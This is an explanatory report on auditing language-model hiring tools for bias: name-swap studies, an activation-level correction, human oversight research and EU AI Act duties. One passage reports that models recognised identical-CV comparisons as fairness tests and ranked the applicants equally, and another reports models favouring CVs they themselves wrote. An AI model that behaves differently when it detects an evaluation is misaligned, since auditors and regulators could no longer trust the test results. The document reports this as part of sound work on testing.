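Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. They sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the name, then counted the replies. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

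A test of the logistics firm's ranking tool would work the same way, with a Moroccan name on one copy of each CV and a Flemish name on the other. Since nothing else differs, any systematic gap in the scores must come from the names. Comparing the firm's real applicants could not isolate the effect of the names, because the applicants also differ in experience.

When the model answers only yes or no, the evidence comes from pairs that receive different answers. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 24,024 pairs of profiles. The model advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. In the remaining pairs, both applicants received the same answer. White names therefore had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points (510 of 24,024 pairs). If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should have divided about evenly.

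The tester also needs to check that the model associates the names with the intended groups, because equal scores might otherwise only mean that the model didn't infer race or gender from the names. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked their models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

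Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both share. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, one version of Gemini scored an underqualified CV lower when it had a man's or a woman's name than when it had no name. Real applicants all have names, so this does not necessarily harm one group more than another, but it shows that irrelevant information affected the score.

Swapping names does not test for proxies, as the example of career gaps showed. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, so they must have come mostly from the rest of the applications. The cause could be either proxies or real differences in qualifications.

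### The first large studies

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They compared 554 CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, using 120 names, and treated the CVs closest to each description as selected. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men's names did worse than another group's names every time.

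The 85% figure is the share of tests that showed a statistically significant difference in favour of White applicants, however small. It does not mean that the models preferred White applicants 85% of the time. The results also depended on features unrelated to ethnicity. Shortening the CVs, which made the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. Using a different rule for how common the names should be could change which race came out ahead in most tests.

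Gaebler and colleagues found moderate differences in the opposite direction. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application to represent four ethnic groups and two genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral summarised every version and rated it from 1 to 5. On average, the models rated women above men, and they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones.

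With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, or supplied only the CV. It also persisted when they replaced the ethnically diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

### Studies of newer models

An, Huang and colleagues tested several common models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), the researchers gave each randomised CV a distinctive name, and the model scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, reports that the models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, even with identical qualifications. An auditor who compared only women with men, or only Black with White applicants, could have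 missed that combination.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the biases An and colleagues found as mild, at 1–2%. But a small gap in scores can become a proportionally larger gap in selection rates when an employer picks only a few people. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tool takes one point from everyone in one group. If the recruiter reads only applications that score in the top half, that group's selection rate falls from 50% to 46%. If the recruiter reads only the top 5%, the rate falls from 5% to about 4%, so the group loses almost a fifth of its places.

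Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on profiles for real entry-level vacancies in the US. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and male names by 1.92. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but a single model is weak evidence about the older generation.

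Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that names now have little effect on average. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

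The researchers also measured how large a bias they could have missed, which few such studies do. They added artificial disparities to their data and reliably detected the larger ones, but not ones as small as those in dispute. Across the three fields, their least sensitive measure could detect only gaps of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. If the top 5% were selected, a penalty of that size would reduce a group's selection rate from 5% to about 3%. For hiring rankings, the researchers used additional data to rule out much smaller penalties.

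Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. They compared surnames linked to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames, and found no significant overall effect. But scores for some pairs of names differed sharply. For one IT job, GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78 on the same CV. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. With 80 names per CV, some large gaps are likely to occur by chance, so these examples do not establish caste bias, though such gaps can still disadvantage individual applicants.

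### Realistic instructions and a correction inside the model

Most of these experiments used short, artificial instructions. Karvonen and Marks started with a similar set-up and told the models in several ways not to discriminate, which almost eliminated the bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

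The effect was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9 points when their instructions included a description of the company Meta and they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective. Removing the description's language about diversity, a possible explanation for the direction of the bias, made little difference.

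The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. A vendor that finds no prejudice in its tool's explanations has therefore not shown that the tool is unbiased.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a correction that changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The correction works in three steps:

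1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction, *u*, along which the groups differ, and calculate the midpoint between them, *b*.
3. While the model reads a CV, move each activation, *v*, to that midpoint along *u*, leaving the rest unchanged: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The adjusted model can still use an applicant's experience, but has less information about gender. In four open-weight models, the correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, although the researchers had calculated the direction from other texts. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

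This correction is more promising than giving the model another instruction to be fair. It also applies the same rule to every applicant, unlike a lower cut-off for one group. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a model through an API would depend on the laboratory to apply it. The experiments covered only Black and White, male and female applicants, and mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. A vendor would have to show that the correction works for Moroccan and Flemish names before relying on it in Belgium.

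### Why the results conflict

| Study | Applications | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Public CVs | Compared texts for similarity | White names usually ahead, female names rarely |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications | Summarised, then rated from 1 to 5 | Women and minorities moderately ahead |
| An and colleagues | Randomised CVs | Scored from 0 to 100 | Women ahead, Black men behind |
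| Karvonen and Marks | Real IT CVs | Decided on interviews, with company details | Black and female candidates ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | Invented profiles for real vacancies | Answered yes or no | White and male names ahead in 2023; later little difference or the reverse |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Invented profiles | Rated, decided and ranked | No reliable difference |
| Roy and colleagues | Model-written CVs for Indian jobs | Scored from 0 to 100 | No significant overall difference |

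Differences between models explain part of this. An embedding model measures how similar texts are, whereas a chatbot gets extra training to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this extra training caused the preference for women and minorities. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the change after 2023. The explanation is plausible, but neither team compared the same model before and after the extra training.

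It can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-3.5 favoured White men in Gao and colleagues' test but women and minorities in Gaebler and colleagues'. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV studies that used the same version and still disagreed. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

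The task probably matters as much as the model. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer in one word, which left it no room to discuss an applicant, whereas Gaebler and colleagues asked for a summary first. The job matters too. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten models and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare.

The order in which applicants are listed can also distort comparisons between them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any ethnic group. Roy and colleagues found the opposite effect. All four of their models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. If a test always lists one group first, researchers can mistake an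 order effect for discrimination.

The models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that differed only in the name, they ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference, but they do make such a comparison useless for measuring bias. The researchers solved this by mixing applications of different quality, after which the models volunteered the fairness or bias explanation only 2% of the time.

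Researchers can also produce an apparent bias by accident. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional tests, changing the wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had appeared on different sets of applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. A vendor that tests a random subset of its CVs could make the same mistake.

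### Disability, age and European applicants

Most of the research concerns race and gender in the United States. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias as underexamined. One exception is Kamruzzaman and Kim's *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), which tested models on candidates who differed only in their answer to a question about disability. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer can avoid this effect by not passing the answers to the tool, though a career gap or voluntary work on a CV may still reveal a disability.

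*BiasLab* (2026) prompted ten models to rate their agreement with the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and then with the opposite claim. Nine favoured older workers, most of them only slightly. This is weak evidence about hiring, because a model's ratings of general claims can differ from how it scores CVs. The paper also cites a study in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified while presenting women as younger and less experienced. An average for all older workers could therefore hide a disadvantage for older women.

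European evidence is limited. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) looks for traces of demographic group in German CVs written by language models, which helps in judging anonymisation but does not show how a tool would score Turkish applicants. The American results are a poor substitute because a model may associate different things with the name Mohamed in Dutch and in English, and studies of Black and White American names cannot show whether a tool treats Moroccan applicants in Antwerp fairly.

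### When a model reads its own writing

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their CVs, and the choice of model may affect their chances. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models consistently preferred CVs they had written to equivalent CVs written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models.

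This is primarily an accuracy problem, because the score rewards writing style. It could become indirect discrimination if members of a protected group, such as older applicants, used these models less. The experiment alone can't establish whether that happens, because it depends on who applies and how they write. A vendor could test for this preference by having its model rewrite a sample of human-written CVs without adding facts, then checking whether the scores rise.

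### Evidence from real hiring

Paired CVs show how a model responds to a name, but not whether an employer hires better people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied this in an experiment with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The experiment drew 70,884 applications, of which 53,660 went directly to the human or AI groups, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

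In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. That is 12% more, or about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports no fall in the productivity of those hired. Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that the AI interviews covered slightly more of the required topics and drew out more relevant information.

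Some of the effect may come from how recruiters judged the interviews. In the human group, they assessed interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they reviewed interviews conducted by the AI. They gave the AI interviews higher scores but relied more on a separate language test. The system had technical problems in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company.

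In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. This is encouraging, but the survey measured only the discrimination that applicants noticed, and they can rarely notice bias in scoring. It does not show whether equally qualified men and women received offers at the same rate. The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking tools, because the AI did not select anyone.

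*Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments that come closer to actual selection. Candidates shortlisted with the help of AI interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from CVs. The paper suggests that the reports may be especially useful for early-career technical jobs, where CVs contain little information. Passing the final interview depends on human judgement, however, and does not measure how well candidates later do the job.

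Records from an employer's ordinary use of a tool can reveal problems that experiments miss. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates with a commercial platform and then choose a shortlist. The platform is not known to use a language model. For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the ratio was 0.79. The totals alone would suggest equal treatment, since women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The overall gap in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's conclusion would have depended on the year it was done.

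These records cannot show what caused the gaps. They contain no information on qualifications, the vendor did not disclose how its matching works, and the agency did not record which search terms its staff used. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. An employer that wants to find the cause of such a gap later has to keep this information from the start.

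### Comparison with human recruiters

Human recruiters also discriminate, so they are not a neutral standard. Besides the 50% advantage in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022). They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises research in which recruiters preferred men in male-dominated occupations and discriminated against applicants because they were older or because of their religion. In one study, a foreign-sounding name hurt men's chances more than women's.

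Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 percentage points exceeded the 1.6-point gap in the human experiment. Such comparisons can mislead, because the same gap matters more when few people succeed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with Black names had a callback rate of about 6.5%, so the gap of about 3.2 points was a relative difference of about 50%. At the 56% rate in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the same gap would be a relative difference of about 6%.

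On simple name tests, current models seem to treat applicants more evenly than American employers did in the field experiments. This counts in the models' favour, and critics who compare hiring software with an ideal recruiter tend to overlook it. But those employers were making real decisions, while the models were answering artificial requests, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points once the requests became more realistic. For disability, religion and most European minorities, there is too little evidence to say whether people or models discriminate more. A favourable comparison would not be a legal defence either, because the equality directives require comparing one applicant's treatment with another's, not a tool's record with a recruiter's.

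### What an auditor could conclude under the AI Act

Since vendors assess their own hiring tools, the person weighing this evidence will usually work for the vendor or a market surveillance authority. Both have to judge the finished system, which limits what research on a model can prove.

| Evidence | What it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published study of the underlying model | The vendor should treat the bias as a possible risk under Article 9 | Whether the vendor's product has it |
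| Paired-CV test of the finished product | A name does or does not change scores for the jobs and languages tested | Effects of proxies, and groups outside the test |
| Questions about the model's opinions | A reason to test further | How the product scores applicants |
| Randomised trial at an employer | The tool improved or worsened the outcomes measured | Fairness between groups, unless the trial measured it |
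| Records from ordinary use | Groups fare differently in practice, so the vendor should investigate under Article 72 | Whether the tool, the applicants or the recruiters caused the gap |

A published study of a model is more useful for warning that a tool built on it may be biased than for showing that the tool is fair. The vendor of the logistics firm's tool might use GPT-5.4-mini, for which Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or gender. They asked the model for a yes or no on short English profiles with American names. The vendor's tool scores full CVs in Dutch from 0 to 100, using its own instructions and a cut-off that admits fifty people. Any of these differences could introduce a bias or remove one. For the same reason, an authority could not prove that this tool discriminates by citing a study in which another model did.

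Bias can differ even between versions of a model. In Gao and colleagues' test, one small Llama model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a larger one released four months later showed no significant gap. A cut-off score chosen for one model may also not suit another. Roy and colleagues calculated the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and it ranged from 53 to 73. A vendor that replaced its model but kept a cut-off of 60 could therefore change who gets an interview.

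Roy and colleagues therefore judge whether the whole configured system is ready for use, including its instructions, output format and permissions. On that view, the system needs a new test after each substantial change to its configuration.

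## Human oversight and the employer's other duties

Testing cannot catch every mistake a hiring tool will make, so the AI Act also requires people to oversee the tool while an employer uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the employer to carry it out. Both apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027. In experiments, however, people who received biased advice on candidates often made biased choices themselves.

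### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's online text of the amended *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the employer to take, or do both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The table lists the five things an overseer must be able to do, with examples of what the provider of a ranking tool might supply.

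| The overseer must be able to | What the vendor might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice faults | Error rates for each type of job, and a warning when a CV is in an untested language |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Occasional files without a score, which the recruiter has to judge alone |
| Interpret the output correctly | The range of scores a CV gets on repeated runs, instead of one number |
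| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control that moves an applicant up or down the list |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button that halts automatic rejections and keeps every application in the queue |

The stop button described in Article 14 matters far more when a tool sends out rejections overnight than when it only produces a list for a recruiter to open. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm certain results, but only for remote biometric identification, so one recruiter may oversee a ranking tool.

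Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before language models existed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers probably have others.

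Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls only on the provider, while many causes of the bias lie with the employer. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many files a recruiter must review each morning. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving over-reliance usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. A recruiter who agrees with the tool may be deferring to it or may have judged that it is right. They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would help, because a vendor could otherwise argue that one sentence in the manual satisfies the article.

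### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the employer's duties. The first is to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the vendor tested the ranking tool on Dutch CVs for warehouse and driving jobs and the instructions limit it to such CVs, the logistics firm may not use it to choose a finance director.

The employer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. An HR assistant who has to ask a manager before overriding a score lacks authority. The Act does not define "support", but it presumably includes enough time. Article 26 otherwise leaves employers free to organise their own staff and resources, so it does not set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per file.

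The employer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It controls the job description and the questions on the application form, but not what applicants write. The requirement that data be representative makes more sense for a tool that evaluates existing staff than for a single CV. For example, a driver's score might be based on data from two weeks of roadworks, which may not reflect the driver's usual performance.

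While the system is running, the employer must monitor it as the instructions describe and pass relevant information to the provider. Two events trigger further duties:

- If the employer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
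- If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

Since a serious incident can include unlawful discrimination, an employer that reports one may be giving the authority evidence against itself. The duty to report also applies only if the employer has identified the incident, which gives employers a reason not to look. A vendor's monitoring instructions could reduce this problem, for example by telling employers to compare the selection rates of women and men every three months and to report back if the gap exceeds a set figure.

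Employers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the employer's control, so when the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the employer should make sure the contract gives it access to them. Six months is short for hiring, because someone rejected in January may not learn until autumn that others had the same experience. However, data protection law bars employers from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

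Article 26 also contains duties to inform workers and applicants, and a duty to cooperate with the authorities.

### The AI literacy duty since July 2026

The AI literacy duty already applies, even if recruiters only use a general chatbot to draft advertisements. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it.

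The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 8 of the amendment that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

A firm could probably meet the new wording with a short course, even if nobody learned much from it. The change will matter less for people who oversee a high-risk hiring tool, because from December 2027 the firm must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, and a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of that.

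### Experiments with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 screening rounds by 528 people in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Four CVs were about equally good, two from White men and two from Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth did not fit the job, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone chose it. Every valid choice therefore gave two places to one group and one to the other.

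Participants first chose without advice, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version either copied or reversed the preferences of real embedding models.

For well-paid jobs, participants gave the two places to White candidates about 49% of the time without AI advice. This rose to 90% when severely biased advice favoured White candidates, and fell to 9% when it favoured the other group. With moderate bias, participants reproduced the advice almost exactly, favouring White candidates in 75% of cases when the AI did so in about 74%.

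The 90% figure works out to interviews for about 95% of the favoured candidates and 55% of the others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. At least one candidate from the other group always got an interview.

Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias in line with common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 points on average, but equally severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. People may therefore miss a bias they do not expect, even if they resist one they recognise.

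The experiment has important limitations. The four suitable candidates were nearly equal, so following the advice did not lower the quality of the choice. Nobody could tell from a single set of five CVs that the advice was biased, so using it to break a tie was not unreasonable. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel rather than professional recruiters. But near-ties are common around the cut-off of a real shortlist, and a biased tie-breaker there would also disadvantage a group.

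### Evidence from professionals

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust, and the professionals earned more if the person they picked had performed well.

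Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and disadvantaged Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

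This raises doubts about Article 14, which relies on awareness. The warning was about the model's bias rather than the participants' own tendency to defer to it, but it was more specific than anything the article requires.

The professionals often overrode the model, however. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Human review can thus fail by accepting a biased recommendation or by overriding a fair one. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, concluded that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

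Evidence from ordinary recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. The study compared women's and men's selection rates as a ratio.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
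|---|---|
| The recommender's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

The result became more balanced as recruiters looked more carefully at candidates on the recommended list. The ratio rose from 0.65 for the candidates they viewed to 0.74 for those whose CV they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted.

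The Danish figures do not prove that oversight caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the 0.81 and 0.85 come from different kinds of jobs. The ratio also does not account for qualifications, and one of the two researchers works for Jobindex. But the conditions differed from those in the American experiment in ways that probably matter. Jobindex hides names and photographs, its recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy, and they can look for candidates the recommender missed.

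### Is human review enough?

Wilson and colleagues write that people favour human review because a person can adapt to circumstances the software's makers did not foresee, answer for the decision, and give reasons that an applicant can challenge. If that person also has the power to reverse any score, a biased recommendation need not harm anyone. On this view, a competent recruiter who makes the final decision is a sufficient safeguard, and the Danish results offer some support for this conclusion.

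The experiments are evidence against this view. Members of the American team argue in a Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people cannot adequately detect the bias that enters their decisions. The economist Johannes Walter complains more broadly in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

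Even a skilled recruiter cannot detect bias against a group by reading one file at a time, because the bias is a pattern across many files. If a tool takes two points from every applicant with a Moroccan name, each score will look plausible on its own, and only a comparison of many scores can reveal the penalty.

Defenders of oversight can reply that better design would correct these faults, and research partly supports this. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in its review of the evidence, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation such as "strong logistics background" would therefore do little, while a link to the line of the CV that mentions a forklift permit might help.

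Making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice generally works better. But three measures of this kind failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They worked least well for participants who do not enjoy thinking hard about problems. An employer therefore can't assume that a technique that worked in another setting will work in its own.

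Training may also help, though the evidence is thin. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. These participants chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result supports more research but doesn't yet justify buying a training course.

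Good design can make human review useful, but review is still not enough on its own. An employer that relies only on recruiters' checks to address bias overestimates what recruiters can see. The Act also seems to treat human review as insufficient by itself, since Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

### Thirty seconds for each file

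Suppose the logistics firm's tool ranks 300 applicants and proposes to invite the top 50. A recruiter has 30 seconds for each file, or two and a half hours in all. The screen shows the score first, then a summary, then a link to the CV. Participants in the American experiment had 48 seconds per CV and still reproduced their tool's bias. With less time and the score shown first, the recruiter will mostly confirm the score.

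The same two and a half hours would achieve more if the recruiter read fewer files properly:

1. The recruiter writes down what the job requires before opening the ranking, and the software hides names and scores.
2. The recruiter reads 40 files drawn at random from the 250 that the tool would reject, for two minutes each.
3. The recruiter reads the 35 files closest to the cut-off, also for two minutes each.
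4. The software then reveals the scores, and the recruiter looks again at every disagreement.

The random sample matters because a recruiter who reads only the shortlist will never see the suitable applicants whom the tool rejected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, defines the main risk in its hiring example as judging applicants to be less suitable than they are. If the tool had wrongly rejected 25 suitable applicants, a sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If it had wrongly rejected only five, the chance would be about 59%. These figures assume that the recruiter recognises a suitable applicant when reading the file.

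A recruiter who finds one such case should read more of the rejected files, and if there are several, the firm should stop using the list and tell the vendor. Recruiters need the authority to do this in practice as well as on paper, and they will not override the list often if their manager counts how many files they review per hour.

The firm should also test whether the recruiter's review catches errors. It could add a few invented CVs with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the recruiter corrects. The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of careful review, because a recruiter who changes nothing may be working with an excellent tool or paying no attention.

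Under this method, nobody reads most of the files, so the firm could not claim that a person had considered every applicant. That matters because the GDPR separately limits automated decisions. Reading all 300 files for two minutes each would take ten hours, a little over one working day. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend filling a job that someone may hold for years, and a firm unwilling to spend it should ask whether it is using the tool to help its recruiter or to replace one.

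### Impact assessments

Before using a high-risk system, certain deployers must also assess how it could affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Deployers of systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance must assess those systems too, but that duty does not cover a bank's hiring tool.

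Article 27 therefore does not apply to most private employers. A city that uses the ranking tool to hire drivers must carry out the assessment, but the logistics firm does not have to, even though the same tool could harm the same applicants. A private hospital that ranks nurses is probably covered, because coverage depends on what the organisation does, not on what it uses the system for. This distinction makes more sense for systems that decide on public benefits than for hiring, where the harm to an applicant hardly depends on who owns the employer.

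The GDPR partly fills the gap. Its Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One case it names is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. A tool that scores applicants and largely determines who gets an interview almost certainly qualifies.

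| | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Any employer whose processing is likely to create a high risk |
| Start date for hiring tools | 2 December 2027 | Already applies |
| Main contents | How, how long and how often the employer will use the system; affected groups; specific harms; human oversight; complaints and other responses if harm occurs | What the employer does with the data and why; whether this is necessary and proportionate; risks to people's rights; measures against them |
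| Role of the authorities | The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results | The employer consults the data protection authority only if a high risk remains |

The two assessments overlap. Under Article 27, if the data protection assessment already meets one of the article's obligations, the fundamental rights assessment complements it. The AI Office must also develop a template questionnaire. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, lists the template among the guidance the Commission planned in its simplification package of November 2025.

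An employer not covered by Article 27 still has to consider discrimination, because the GDPR's data protection impact assessment covers risks to rights in general, not only to privacy. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare this assessment, including what the instructions say about accuracy and known risks. The GDPR also requires the logistics firm to justify why it needs to score applicants at all, which Article 27 does not.

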